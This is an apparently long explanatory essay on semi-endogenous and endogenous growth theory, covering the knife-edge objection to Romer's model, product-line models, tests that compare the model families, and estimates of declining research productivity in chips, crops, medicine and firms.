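The formula gives a bleak forecast if the population stops growing or shrinks. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Jones notes that women in high-income countries already have fewer than two children on average, and that the world's population may well decline in the long run instead of levelling off. If it does decline, living standards stagnate while the population gradually disappears.

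The next table shows this for three paths of research effort. In each case, λ is 1 and technology initially grows by 1.3 percent a year.

| Research effort from now on | φ = 1: growth rate after 100 years | φ = −2.1: growth rate after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Grows by 1% a year | 3.5% | 0.4% |
| Stays constant | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Shrinks by 1% a year | 0.5% | 0.1% |

If research effort stays constant, technology keeps growing by 1.3 percent a year in Romer's model, but with φ at −2.1 the growth rate halves within 25 years and keeps falling.

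If the number of researchers keeps falling, technology eventually levels off in both models. It reaches about 3.6 times its starting level if φ is 1, as in Romer's model, and about 1.7 times if φ is −2.1.

Jones doesn't treat this as a forecast for the next few decades, because research effort can grow faster than population for a long time if China and India train more scientists, or if women who would once have been kept out of research become inventors. He also mentions the more distant possibility that AI could help or replace researchers. In the formula, n is the growth rate of research effort, whether it comes from people or machines, so an economy in which machines did the research would no longer need a growing population to sustain growth.

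## The knife-edge objection and the replies to it

Romer's model yields steady growth from a constant number of researchers only if φ equals 1. Economists call this kind of requirement a knife-edge assumption. In *Knife-edge conditions in the modeling of long-run growth regularities*, Growiec (2010) defines a condition as knife-edge if the set of values that satisfy it has an empty interior, meaning that values that break the condition lie arbitrarily close to every value that satisfies it. Requiring φ to equal 1 is knife-edge because even 0.999 and 1.001 break the condition, whereas requiring φ to be below 1 is not, since a φ of 0.8 stays below 1 after a small change.

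The objection to Romer's model runs as follows:

1. Nothing in the economics of research makes φ equal to 1.
2. If φ is slightly below 1, the growth that a constant research effort produces fades towards zero. If φ is slightly above 1, technology becomes infinite on a finite date.
3. A theory that needs φ to be exactly 1 therefore rests on a coincidence, and its long-run conclusions fail if the coincidence is even slightly inexact.

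### Does anything make φ equal to 1?

φ is the net effect of standing on shoulders and fishing out, and there is no obvious reason why it should come out at exactly 1.

Some economists have offered reasons for φ to equal 1. In a 1992 model by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, each innovation raises the quality of a product by a fixed percentage. If a team of a given size makes a fixed number of innovations a year, technology grows at a constant rate, which is the same as φ = 1. But this leaves open why the hundredth improvement to an engine should be as large, in percentage terms, as the first and take no more work. For computer chips, at least, keeping up the same percentage gains eventually took 18 times as much work.

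Howitt's later work has a better argument, which Ha and Howitt (2006) set out in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D*. They accept that innovations get more expensive as technology becomes more complex. But better technology also makes the economy richer and gives researchers better equipment, so a fixed share of national income buys more research every year. If the cost of an innovation rises in exact proportion to the level of technology, A, the two effects cancel, and spending a constant share of income on research sustains constant growth.

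This may be a reason to expect a value near 1, but it doesn't establish that the value is exactly 1. If the cost of an innovation rose by 1.05 percent for every 1 percent rise in A, growth would fade just as it does when φ is 0.95.

### How much a small departure matters

The second step of the objection is correct, but it leaves out how long the trouble takes to arrive. With constant research effort and an initial growth rate of g₀, the idea production function gives a growth rate after t years of

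g = g₀ / (1 + (1 − φ)·g₀·t)

The table starts every case at 2 percent a year, with technology at 1.

| φ | Growth rate after 100 years | Growth rate after 1,000 years | Technology after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 0.2% | 4.0 |
| 0.95 | 1.8% | 1.0% | 6.7 |
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 7.4 |
| 1.05 | 2.2% | infinite technology in year 1,000 | 8.2 |
| 1.5 | infinite technology in year 100 | – | – |

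When φ is below 1, the growth rate halves after 1/((1 − φ)·g₀) years, where g₀ is the initial growth rate. When φ is above 1 by the same amount, technology becomes infinite after the same number of years. If g₀ is 2 percent, this takes 1,000 years when φ differs from 1 by 0.05 and 100 years when it differs by 0.5.

The knife-edge objection is decisive for the very long run. After a thousand years, technology is about 485 million times its starting level if φ is 1 and about a million times if φ is 0.95. Growiec points out that no data set can distinguish 1 from a value close enough to it, so no measurement could justify a forecast that far ahead.

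The knife-edge objection matters little over a century. After 100 years, an economy with a φ of 0.95 is 9 percent behind one with a φ of 1 and grows 0.2 percentage points more slowly. Jones's 1995 comparison of American growth before and after the Second World War could not have detected so small a difference, because its confidence interval was more than 3.5 points wide. If φ were 0.95 and research effort were constant, Romer's model would be an excellent guide to growth in the lifetime of anyone now alive.

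Jones comes close to saying this in his 2004 chapter. He writes that nothing in the evidence "necessarily rules out φ = .95", and that the economics of φ = 0.95 can't be very different from the economics of φ = 1.

The second half of that remark can support either side, because research effort has not been constant. Suppose λ is 1, growth was 2 percent in 1950, and the number of researchers then rose by 4.8 percent a year, as it did in the five leading economies. By 1993 technology would have been growing by about 16 percent a year with φ at 1 and about 14 percent with φ at 0.95, and neither happened. A φ of 0.95 can fit the record only if λ is tiny. To match the ratio of 0.27 that Jones fitted to American growth, λ would have to be about 0.014, which means that doubling the number of researchers raised their yearly output by 1 percent.

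The main problem for Romer's model is therefore the history of research effort, which suggests that φ is well below 1. If that history had suggested a φ of about 1, the model's need for φ to be exactly 1 would have been a minor worry.

### More products, the same research on each

In the late 1990s Alwyn Young, Pietro Peretto, Elias Dinopoulos and Peter Thompson, and Aghion and Howitt found a way to keep φ at 1 and still account for the historical record. Economists often call their models Schumpeterian, after Joseph Schumpeter, who described growth as new products displacing old ones. The number of product lines matters most here, so "product-line models" is a clearer name.

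In these models, research can improve an existing product or add a new one. Growth depends on how much research goes into each product line, because research that improves tyres does not improve toothpaste.

Suppose a country has 10,000 researchers and 1,000 product lines, so ten researchers work on each line. If the population doubles, the number of researchers rises to 20,000. The number of product lines also doubles, to 2,000, because there are more people to start businesses with new products. Ten researchers still work on each line, so each line improves at the same rate as before. The number of researchers has doubled without raising growth, which matches the pattern Jones found in the data.

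If the government instead persuades twice as many people to become researchers while the population stays the same, there are twenty researchers per line and growth is permanently faster. The models keep Romer's most attractive conclusion, that policy can change the long-run growth rate, but drop the prediction that larger economies grow faster. Long-run growth in these models also doesn't require a growing population.

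Jones (1998), in *Growth*, a short paper on these models, shows what they need instead. Let N be the population, s the share of people who do research and Q the number of product lines, and suppose that

Q = N^κ

where κ (kappa) is the percentage by which the number of product lines rises when population rises by 1 percent. (Jones writes this exponent as β, but it has nothing to do with the β that equals 1 − φ.) Research per line is then s·N/N^κ, and with λ at 1 technology within each line grows at the rate

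g = δ·s·N^(1−κ)·A^(φ−1)

If φ and κ are both 1, the last two terms disappear and g = δ·s, so the growth rate depends only on the share of people who do research. If either exponent differs from 1, the growth rate also depends on population or technology. The next table gives the long-run result for each combination when population keeps growing.

| | κ below 1 | κ = 1 | κ above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
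| φ below 1 | Growth depends on population growth | Growth depends on population growth | Growth depends on population growth |
| φ = 1 | Growth speeds up as population rises | Growth depends on the research share | Growth depends on population growth |
| φ above 1 | Growth explodes | Growth explodes | Growth explodes or depends on population growth |

Only the middle cell has the result that Young and the others wanted. Their reply to an objection about one exact value therefore requires two exact values, which Jones later called a "double knife-edge". In a 2000 paper, Chol-Won Li also examined what endogenous growth requires when there are two kinds of research.

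The exact value of κ is as hard to justify as the exact value of φ. Jones gives one way it could arise. Suppose people create new product lines at the rate Q̇ = N·Q^γ, where γ describes how existing products affect the creation of new ones. In the long run κ equals 1/(1 − γ), so it is 1 only if γ is 0, meaning existing products neither help nor hinder the launch of another. If they help a little, with γ at 0.1, κ is about 1.11.

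But here too, small departures from the exact value take a long time to matter. With κ at 0.9, a doubling of the population raises the number of researchers per line by 7 percent. If population grows by 1 percent a year, a growth rate of 2 percent rises to about 2.1 percent in 70 years and reaches 4 percent only after 700. A reader who accepts φ = 1 as an approximation for a century has no special reason to reject κ = 1.

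Ha and Howitt instead defend the two exact values by arguing that a theory is easier to refute if it fixes φ and κ in advance than if it lets them take any value below 1. Such a theory can also explain the data without assuming very slow adjustment. These are good reasons to test it first, but they don't make its forecasts for the distant future more reliable.

Population still affects income in these models. Consumers gain from having more kinds of goods, so a larger country has a higher income per person, and population growth adds to the income growth that comes from research. Jones remarks that three of the papers he reviewed had "growth without scale effects" in their titles, although all the models have a scale effect on the level of income.

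### Jones's model needs an exact value too

The defenders of Romer's model can also turn the objection round. Jones's model relies on steady population growth in the long run, and that requires an equation of its own:

Ṅ = n·N

The number of people added each year is proportional to the existing population, N. If the exponent on N were 0.95 instead of 1, population growth would fade just as technology growth does in the table above.

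Jones accepted this and generalised it into what economists call the linearity critique. He argued that any model that yields constant exponential growth must contain an equation of the form Ẋ = α·X, with an exponent of 1 on X, and that choosing between growth theories means choosing what X should be. Growiec lists the candidates. If X is physical capital, saving alone sustains growth in the model. If X is human capital, education does. If X is technology, the model is Romer's, and if X is the labour force, it is Jones's.

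Jones thought that an exponent of exactly 1 was most natural in the equation for population growth, because people "reproduce in proportion to their number". This is a better reason than anyone has given for φ = 1. A couple in a country of 100 million can have as many children as a couple in a country of 10 million, so doubling the number of couples should double the number of births. This argument does not apply to research, because a second team may find that the first has already made the discovery.

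Robert Solow disagreed, and Growiec quotes his reply that birth rates can and probably do depend on the size of the population, that fertility in rich societies is a social matter, and that environmental and social factors can lead to a logistic curve, on which growth slows as a population nears a ceiling. Birth rates in rich countries have fallen below replacement level, which supports Solow. The proportional equation may describe the biology correctly, but its growth rate n has not stayed constant.

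Growiec then argued in *Beyond the Linearity Critique* that any model with steady exponential growth must contain a knife-edge condition, so having one is no reason to reject a model. His 2010 paper extends the result to any sufficiently smooth growth pattern that an economist fixes in advance, including the logistic curve.

The proof starts with a growth model written as a set of equations, F = 0, that link the levels of technology, capital and other variables to their rates of change. Suppose that a particular path, such as 2 percent growth forever, solves these equations. If we add a small constant, ε, to one of them, the left side of that equation equals ε instead of zero on the old path, so the path no longer solves the model. Since ε can be as small as we like, every model that generates the chosen path has models arbitrarily close to it that don't.

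This alone would allow the neighbours to behave almost identically. Growiec also proved a stronger result, which applies to every model in which something grows without limit. One can always add a term, with a coefficient as small as one likes, that either stops the growth at a ceiling or sends it to infinity in finite time. Take a quantity X that starts at 1 and follows

Ẋ = 0.02·X + c·X²

If c is zero, X grows by 2 percent a year forever. If c is −0.00001, X can never exceed 2,000. If c is +0.00001, X becomes infinite after about 380 years. After the first century, however, X is 7.39 if c is zero, 7.37 if c is negative and 7.41 if c is positive.

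Growiec's theorem rules out the simplest version of the objection. A knife-edge assumption is not enough reason to reject Romer's model, since Jones's model contains one too and so would any replacement. Economists still have to compare the particular assumptions, asking which is closest to the truth and what happens when each is slightly wrong.

Romer's explanation of growth depends on an exact condition, while Jones needs one only to make growth constant. If population growth drifts from 1 percent to half a percent, Jones can put the new figure into his growth formula and the formula still holds. If φ drifts from 1 to 0.95, Romer's claim that a constant research effort sustains growth indefinitely becomes false, though the error is small over a century.

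Nobody has observed exactly constant growth, and a model that doesn't require a parameter to take an exact value can produce growth as steady as the American record. Growth would be that steady with a φ of 0.95 and constant research effort, or with the long series of level effects in Jones's account of American growth.

### Testing one family against the other

Product-line models and Jones's model both fit the historical record that contradicts Romer's equation. In Jones's model, sustained growth requires research effort to keep growing, while in product-line models a constant share of resources in research is enough.

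Ha and Howitt noticed that American history between 1950 and 2000 can be used to tell these two requirements apart. The number of researchers in the five leading economies grew throughout, but its growth rate fell more than threefold. If growth depends on the growth of research effort, TFP growth should have fallen too, perhaps after rising for a while. Instead it averaged 1.4 percent a year with no overall trend, declining until about 1975 and then rising. American spending on research and development stayed between 2.1 and 2.9 percent of GDP from 1957 to 2000.

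Ha and Howitt then tested for cointegration. Two series that each drift upwards are cointegrated if some weighted combination of them keeps returning to a fixed level. In Jones's model, the logarithms of technology and research effort should be cointegrated, but Ha and Howitt could not reject the hypothesis of no cointegration for any of the three measures of research effort they tried. In product-line models, research effort relative to the size of the economy should itself keep returning to a fixed level, and all seven measures of this that they tried passed the test.

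Finally, they fitted both models to data up to 1980, 1985, 1990 or 1995 and used each to forecast productivity up to 2000. The average error was 8.51 for Jones's model and 4.35 for the product-line model, because Jones's model kept forecasting a slowdown in years when productivity growth was speeding up.

This is a serious piece of evidence, but it has several weak points, some of which Ha and Howitt report themselves.

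- **Defence and space.** The steady share of GDP depends on counting military and space research, which was over half of the American total in some years. Without it, the share trends clearly upwards, and the growth rate of the number of researchers no longer falls significantly. Ha and Howitt concede that on this measure the trends suit Jones's model better, though their cointegration tests and forecasts still favour the other side. They prefer the full total because modern computers and aircraft owe so much to military research.
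- **Fit.** Over the whole period, neither model tracks productivity much better than a straight line does. The typical error is 4.35 for Jones's model, 4.49 for the product-line model and 4.67 for the line. The best-fitting φ in Jones's model is −4.9, while the other model fixes it at 1. When values so far apart fit almost equally well, fifty years of national productivity data say little about φ on their own.
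- **The second exact value.** When they let φ and κ vary together, all nine of their estimates of κ were above 1, ranging from 1.10 to 2.25, and three were more than two standard errors above it. They read this as evidence against Jones, whose model needs κ below 1. It is also awkward for a theory that needs κ to be 1.
- **The end date.** The data stop in 2000, during a productivity boom. Converted to conventional units, Ha and Howitt's TFP growth averaged about 1.0 percent a year. From 2007 to 2019, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figure was 0.6 percent. The slowdown that Jones's model kept forecasting did arrive, though one slowdown can have many causes.

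Other early tests mostly agreed with Ha and Howitt. Christopher Laincz and Peretto tested the product-line mechanism directly, using research staff per business establishment as a proxy for research per product line, and reported that American data from 1964 to 2001 fitted the models' predictions. Madsen (2008), in *Semi-endogenous versus Schumpeterian growth models*, tested the idea production function on international data, and Growiec cites the result alongside Ha and Howitt's as a sign that the exact condition may belong in the production of knowledge after all.

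Herzer (2020), in a review also titled *Semi-endogenous versus Schumpeterian growth models*, examined 17 studies that tested the two families against each other. He found much support for the product-line models, but also at least one significant flaw in every study. Some counted patents as units of knowledge. Some regressed one trending series on another, which can produce a strong correlation between unrelated things. Others filled gaps in the research data by interpolating between the years they had. Ha and Howitt did this too, using Jones's estimates of the number of researchers outside the United States before 1965. Herzer also warns that the standard test for whether a series returns to a fixed level can wrongly indicate that it does if the economist allows for too few lags. Ha and Howitt's evidence that research intensity is stable depends on tests of this type.

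A more basic difficulty, clear from Herzer's equations, is that both theories imply a constant growth rate and a constant share of resources in research once an economy has settled into balanced growth. Finding that growth and the research share are constant therefore supports neither theory. The theories predict different things only while the research share is changing. A rising share should make growth accelerate in product-line models, whereas in Jones's model a steadily rising share can accompany constant growth for decades.

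Herzer's own tests use data from 1980 to 2014 for the United States and, separately, for 19 other rich countries. He measures technology by TFP and research effort by the number of researchers, without filling in missing years. He finds strong evidence for Jones's side. Thirty-five years is a short period for testing a long-run relationship, so the results for the 19 countries together deserve more weight than the result for the United States alone.

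Kruse‐Andersen (2023), in *Testing R&D‐Based Endogenous Growth Models*, uses a longer American series, from 1953 to 2018, and a general model that contains each family as a special case. The test is based on how the level of technology relates to the share of resources in research and the number of workers. If φ is below 1, a higher research share raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate, so technology, the research share and employment should move together over long periods. If φ is 1, a higher research share raises the long-run growth rate, and no fixed relationship between the levels can hold.

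Kruse-Andersen finds evidence against the fully endogenous models and for the alternatives, including Jones's. An earlier working paper, also called *Testing R&D-Based Endogenous Growth Models*, used data up to 2014 and supported Jones's model more strongly. It forecast that growth in American GDP per worker would eventually settle between zero and 1.1 percent a year.

These later studies benefit from data from after 2000, and they shift the evidence towards a φ below 1. They can't be used to distinguish a φ of 0.95 from 1, but their estimates are not close to 1. Kruse‐Andersen's estimates are consistently in line with fishing out. Measuring technology in a different unit could change that result to standing on shoulders, but it would not raise φ to 1.

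## How φ is estimated, and what the estimates show

Economists can't determine φ from national productivity data, since in Ha and Howitt's tests a φ of −4.9 fitted the historical US data about as well as a φ of 1. Changes in individual products may also not show up in national totals. Bloom and colleagues therefore measured research productivity separately for technologies in chips, crops and medicine, as well as for individual firms and the whole US economy. Most later disputes about φ concern their results.

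### Growth divided by researchers

Research productivity in each period is the growth rate of a technology, such as transistors per chip or bushels of corn per acre, divided by the number of "effective researchers". Bloom and colleagues calculate this number by dividing research spending by the average income of American men with a college degree. If chip companies spend $150 million in a year when that average is $50,000, they count as employing 3,000 effective researchers, even if some of the money was spent on equipment.

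Dividing research spending by wages matters because wages rise with technology. In Romer's model, a constant number of researchers keeps technology growing at a constant rate, but their pay rises every year. Dividing growth by research spending in dollars would therefore show research productivity falling, even though ideas had not become harder to find. Dividing growth by the number of researchers avoids this error.

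For the whole US economy, Bloom and colleagues measure growth by TFP and research spending by investment in "intellectual property products", which is mostly research and development but also includes software, books, music and films. Research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the early 2000s, or 4.3 percent a year, while TFP growth fell somewhat. Research productivity fell by a factor of 41, or 5.1 percent a year. At that rate it halves about every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort that often to keep technology growing at a constant rate.

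### From the rate of decline to β

If λ is 1, the β form of the idea production function reduces to

research productivity = δ·A^(−β)

When A grows at the rate g, A^(−β) shrinks at the rate β·g. Research productivity therefore falls at the rate β·g, and

β = (rate at which research productivity falls) / g

For chips, research productivity fell by 6.8 percent a year while the number of transistors grew by 35 percent, so β is 6.8/35, or about 0.2. For the US economy, research productivity fell by 5.1 percent a year while TFP grew by a little over 1.6 percent, so β is about 3.1 (the 2017 draft had 3.4). The two rates of decline are similar, but β for the economy is about sixteen times β for chips.

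Each doubling of the number of transistors on a chip raised the research needed for the next doubling by about 14 percent. Compounded over the 21 or so doublings between 1971 and 2014, that gives the 18-fold rise in research effort. A single doubling of American TFP, by contrast, raises the research needed for the next one more than eightfold (2^3.1 ≈ 8.6).

The rate at which a field's research productivity declines mostly reflects how fast the field is hiring researchers. If technology grows at a constant rate, research productivity has to fall as fast as research effort rises. Bloom and colleagues suggest that chip research expanded so quickly because nearly every industry uses information technology, and demand for better chips grew fast enough to make the extra research worth paying for.

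The next table applies the formula to their other cases. It assumes that λ is 1, so φ is 1 − β and λ/β is 1/β.

| Measure of technology | Period | Yearly fall in research productivity | β | φ | λ/β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, TFP | 1930–2015 | 5.1% | 3.1 | −2.1 | 0.32 |
| Chips, transistors | 1971–2014 | 6.8% | 0.2 | 0.8 | 5 |
| Corn yield (seeds) | 1969–2009 | 9.9% | 7.2 | −6.2 | 0.14 |
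| Corn yield (seeds and crop protection) | 1969–2009 | 6.2% | 4.5 | −3.5 | 0.22 |
| Soybean yield (seeds) | 1969–2009 | 7.3% | 6.3 | −5.3 | 0.16 |
| Wheat yield (seeds) | 1969–2009 | 6.1% | 6.8 | −5.8 | 0.15 |
| Cotton yield (seeds) | 1969–2009 | 3.4% | 2.5 | −1.5 | 0.40 |
| Cotton yield (seeds and crop protection) | 1969–2009 | rises 1.3% | −0.9 | 1.9 | – |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2015 | 3.5% | – | – | – |
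| Years of life saved, cancer | 1975–2006 | 5.1% | – | – | – |
| Years of life saved, heart disease | 1968–2011 | 7.2% | – | – | – |
| Firms, sales | three decades | 11.1% | 1.1 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Firms, employment | three decades | 14.5% | 1.8 | −0.8 | 0.6 |
| Firms, sales per worker | three decades | 4.5% | 1.1 | −0.1 | 0.9 |

The last column shows how many times technology doubles for each doubling of research effort, if both grow steadily. The figure is about five for chips and about one seventh for corn yields, which means seed companies and public laboratories would need to double their research effort about seven times to double corn yields once.

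β is above 0, and φ therefore below 1, in every row that has a value except one. The exception is cotton with crop protection included, where research effort rose only 1.7-fold in forty years and yields grew faster at the end than at the start. Taken literally, a φ of 1.9 means that cotton yields were heading for infinity. A likelier explanation is that yields on real farms also depend on the weather, on pests and on how much fertiliser farmers use, and for cotton these influences swamped a small change in research.

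Yields and transistor counts have no common scale, so the φ column does not rank the fields.

**Medicine.** The medical rows have no β because Bloom and colleagues did not use percentage growth there. They counted years of life saved, since life expectancy in rich countries has risen by a roughly constant number of years per decade. For drugs, they counted new approvals. The number of approvals a year showed little trend while research effort rose ninefold, so each new drug took several times as much research in 2014 as in 1970. If A is the number of drugs approved so far and λ is 1, φ is below 0, because the same research effort adds fewer drugs as A grows.

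For diseases, Bloom and colleagues had no spending figures, so they measured research effort by the number of scientific publications, or of publications reporting clinical trials. Research productivity for cancer fell by only 0.6 percent a year when they counted all publications, but by 5.1 percent when they counted only those reporting trials. Scientists may also publish more papers for the same amount of work than they used to. The medical results support the general pattern, but I would not rely on the size of the estimated declines.

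The firm rows come from American companies listed on the stock market since 1980. To be included, a company had to report research spending and show positive growth in at least two consecutive decades. With growth measured by sales, 469 companies could be followed for three decades. Research productivity rose in 12 percent of them and stayed roughly constant in 4 percent. Dropping the requirement of positive growth and treating any growth below 1 percent as 1 percent added 517 companies and left the average decline in research productivity at about 10 percent a year. The firm data are weaker evidence than the chip data because sales can grow for reasons unrelated to new ideas.

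Researchers have found similar results in Germany, using a survey that covers more small and privately held companies. According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science*, German research staff grew 3.3 percent a year and research productivity fell 5.2 percent a year.

These results count against the simplest product-line models, in which research on each product keeps its productivity and only the number of products grows. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that research productivity could be falling within every product while inventing entirely new products stays as easy as ever, provided that the number of people working on new products has not grown. They think this unlikely, because no existing model explains why that number would not grow with the population.

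### What counts as research effort

Estimates of growth in transistors per chip are about as good as economic data get. Estimates of the research behind that growth are much less certain, because companies do not report how much of their spending went toward putting more transistors on a chip. Bloom and colleagues used patents as a guide to that share. In 1970, for example, 75 percent of Intel's patents were in semiconductors, but by 2010 only 8 percent were.

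The estimate of β depends on how research effort is counted. Effort rose 8-fold on the narrowest industry-wide measure and 26-fold on the broadest. Dividing the corresponding rates of decline by 35 percent gives β values of 0.14 and 0.22. With Intel alone, effort rose 347-fold and β is 0.39, but Intel did only 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971, so this mostly measures Intel's growth. *Estimating Idea Production* warns that in young fields, a narrow measure of effort starts from a low base and can grow far faster than a broad one.

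The choice of cases also depends on what economists can measure. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the price of light, which has a long and careful historical series, but they could not add up all the research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs that had made light cheaper. The table therefore omits technologies that depend on many kinds of research, where spillovers between fields may be especially strong.

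For agriculture, the estimate of β also depends on whether the input is American or global research. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”*, measured technology by the TFP of American farming as a whole and found a β of about 1.6 with American research and about 2.7 with global research. Both are far below the figure for corn yields. According to an OECD essay, these broader measures of farm technology also show a slowdown, which neither climate change nor pests can easily explain.

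The appendix also tests the wage series that Bloom and colleagues use to convert research spending into research effort. As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less talented, so average graduate pay would rise more slowly than the pay of a graduate of constant ability. Dividing spending by average pay would then overstate the growth of research effort. The next table shows β with the original wage series, with one that grows a percentage point faster each year, and with GDP per person in place of wages.

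| | College wage | College wage + 1 point a year | GDP per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 3.1 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Chips | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Corn (seeds) | 7.2 | 6.4 | 6.3 |
| Cotton (seeds) | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Firms, sales | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If wages grow one percentage point a year faster, research effort grows a point slower and research productivity falls a point slower. β is the rate of that fall divided by g, the growth rate of technology, so β drops by 1 percent/g. The drop is 0.6 for an economy whose technology grows by 1.6 percent a year, but only 0.03 for chips, where g is much larger. Correcting the count of researchers therefore changes β a good deal for the whole economy but very little for chips.

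Only an enormous measurement error could bring the economy's β down to 0, though. Measured research effort grew by 4.3 percent a year while research productivity fell by 5.1 percent a year. For φ to equal 1 with λ at 1, true research effort would have had to shrink by 0.8 percent a year for eight decades.

### Are researchers less able than they used to be?

Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that the quality of researchers fell a lot. The share of American workers who do research has roughly tripled since the 1960s. If the people best suited to research were already doing it, most of the newcomers must be worse at it.

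Bloom and colleagues divide spending by graduates' average pay, which corrects for only part of this. Ekerdt and Wu instead built a model in which people differ in ability and choose whether to go to college and then whether to do research. They estimated it from census data and a survey of American graduates.

Their main evidence on ability comes from people who changed jobs. Researchers who moved to other work earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that researchers on the margin of leaving are less able than the average researcher. Graduates who moved into research earned more than those who stayed out. The spread of researchers' earnings had also widened since 1960, as one would expect if research was taking in less able people than before.

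From this, Ekerdt and Wu conclude that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49 percent between 1960 and 2017, mainly because college education expanded. The share of graduates who became researchers declined, which raised the average slightly.

*Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2026), a supplement to the paper, adds some evidence that does not depend on pay. Scientists and engineers in a cohort of young Americans first surveyed in 1997 scored lower on a standard aptitude test than those in the 1979 cohort, while other workers' scores did not show this decline. Inventors whose first patent came in the 2010s received about 43 percent fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent. Ekerdt and Wu note that the drop in citations may partly reflect the growing amount that inventors have to learn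 first.

This changes L in the estimate. A fall of 49 percent over 57 years is about 1.2 percent a year, so true research effort grew about 1.2 percentage points a year more slowly than the number of researchers. Subtracting the whole 1.2 points from Bloom and colleagues' 5.1 percent lowers β for the US economy from 3.1 to about 2.4 and raises φ from −2.1 to about −1.4.

Ekerdt and Wu find a larger effect with their own model and data. In their calculation, long-run growth is 1.85 times as high once falling researcher ability is separated from the difficulty of finding ideas. Because long-run growth is λn/β, this is equivalent to dividing β by 1.85, which would lower it from 3.1 to about 1.7 and put φ at −0.7, still well below 1.

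The distinction matters most for forecasts. Falling ability will stop reducing research productivity once the share of people doing research stops rising, but β will keep reducing it for as long as technology improves.

### Laboratory equipment

Growiec, Peter McAdam and Jakub Mućk have argued for treating research capital, such as laboratory instruments and computers, as a separate input in the idea production function. Bloom and colleagues include spending on equipment in their measure of research effort, but they convert it into a number of researchers at the going wage, so a fall in the price of equipment does not show up as a rise in research effort.

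Suppose, for illustration, that half of research spending goes on equipment, that researchers and equipment combine in a Cobb-Douglas production function with equal weights, and that equipment gets 4 percent cheaper each year relative to wages. Equipment then grows 4 percentage points a year faster than the wage-based measure of research effort, and the combined input grows 2 points faster. For chips, effort would grow by 8.8 percent a year instead of 6.8, and β would rise from 0.19 to 0.25. For the US economy, β would rise from 3.1 to about 4.3.

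Counting equipment as research effort lowers the estimate of φ, whereas correcting for researchers' falling ability raises it. Counting equipment also changes what φ means. The wage-based measure leaves the benefits of better equipment in φ, since past discoveries made that equipment possible. Once equipment counts as research effort, φ covers only the help that researchers get from knowledge itself. The wage-based measure is therefore the right one for asking whether a constant population can sustain growth, but estimating what happens when a laboratory gets more computers requires counting the computers.

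### Why the data usually give only λ/β

So far λ has been 1 by assumption. In principle, economists could estimate it along with β. Taking logarithms of the β form gives

ln g = ln δ + λ·ln L − β·ln A

A regression can estimate the coefficients on both research effort (ln L) and technology (ln A) only if effort and technology move independently. They usually rise together, so ln L is nearly proportional to ln A.

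With chips, every pair of values for which λ × 6.8 = β × 35 fits the record equally well:

| λ | β | φ | λ/β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 5.1 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 5.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 5.1 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 5.1 |

The data determine the last column but not the others. This is enough for a long-run growth forecast, because the growth formula uses only λ/β, but not for questions about timing, such as how much faster chips would have improved next year if companies had doubled their research staff overnight.

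If research effort suddenly doubled, the stock of knowledge would barely change at first, so the growth rate would jump by a factor of 2^λ. Economists could estimate λ from the size of the jump and β from the speed at which growth then slowed. But real research budgets change gradually, and projects take years to affect products. In one calculation for semiconductors, Bloom and colleagues assumed a lag of five years. A small jump spread over several years is hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations in growth.

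*Estimating Idea Production* compares four ways of dealing with this. The simplest is to divide the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research effort. This gives a direct but rough estimate of λ/β, and it assumes that technology and research effort have both been growing steadily. A regression like the one above and a full statistical model of how progress fluctuates both need a lot of data. When data are scarce, economists can combine them with a prior, a starting range of plausible values for each parameter, but the result then depends partly on the range they chose.

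The survey also tests whether a model that includes research effort fits the history of a technology better than one with λ set to 0, in which research makes no difference. Often, none of the available measures of effort improves the fit significantly. This is not taken to mean that research is useless. But if a series is too short and smooth to show that λ is above 0, it also can't show whether λ is 0.5 or 1.

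Another approach is to pool many studies in a meta-regression, which examines how published estimates vary with study design. According to the survey, Neves and Sequeira did this for φ in 2018 and found only weakly diminishing returns to a larger stock of ideas, which puts φ not far below 1. In 2020, Sequeira and Neves did the same for research effort and found fairly strong diminishing returns, which puts λ well below 1.

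This can be consistent with Bloom and colleagues' values for the US economy, a λ of 1 and a φ of −2.1, because a low λ with a φ near 1 can give the same ratio λ/(1 − φ) as a λ of 1 with a negative φ. Their values give a ratio of 0.32, which also fits a φ of 0.5 and a λ of 0.16. The studies also use different units, since many of them measure new knowledge by patents instead of TFP.

Dividing the average λ from one meta-regression by 1 minus the average φ from the other does not give a reliable estimate of λ/β. Within a single data set, a λ that is too high usually comes with a β that is too high, as in the chip table, so the errors largely cancel in the ratio. There is no reason to expect them to cancel when the two averages come from different collections of studies.

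### Harder to find ideas, or harder to turn them into growth?

Some economists accept that growth per researcher has fallen but deny that ideas are getting harder to find. *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, presents a study that follows the patents of all American firms over 45 years. The study splits the path from research to growth into two steps and examines each one.

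It finds no decline in the first step, from research to patents. Patents per unit of research spending and staff rose on average, and the percentage rise in patents associated with a 1 percent rise in research was flat or increasing. In the second step, firms whose patents grew faster also had faster growth in labour productivity, and this relationship stayed fairly steady.

The study measures A by a count of ideas instead of by productivity. The rise in patents per researcher suggests that φ is above 0 in patent units, but it does not show that φ is 1. A φ of 1 would require patents per researcher to rise in proportion to the total stock of patents, and a rise alone is also compatible with a φ of 0.3.

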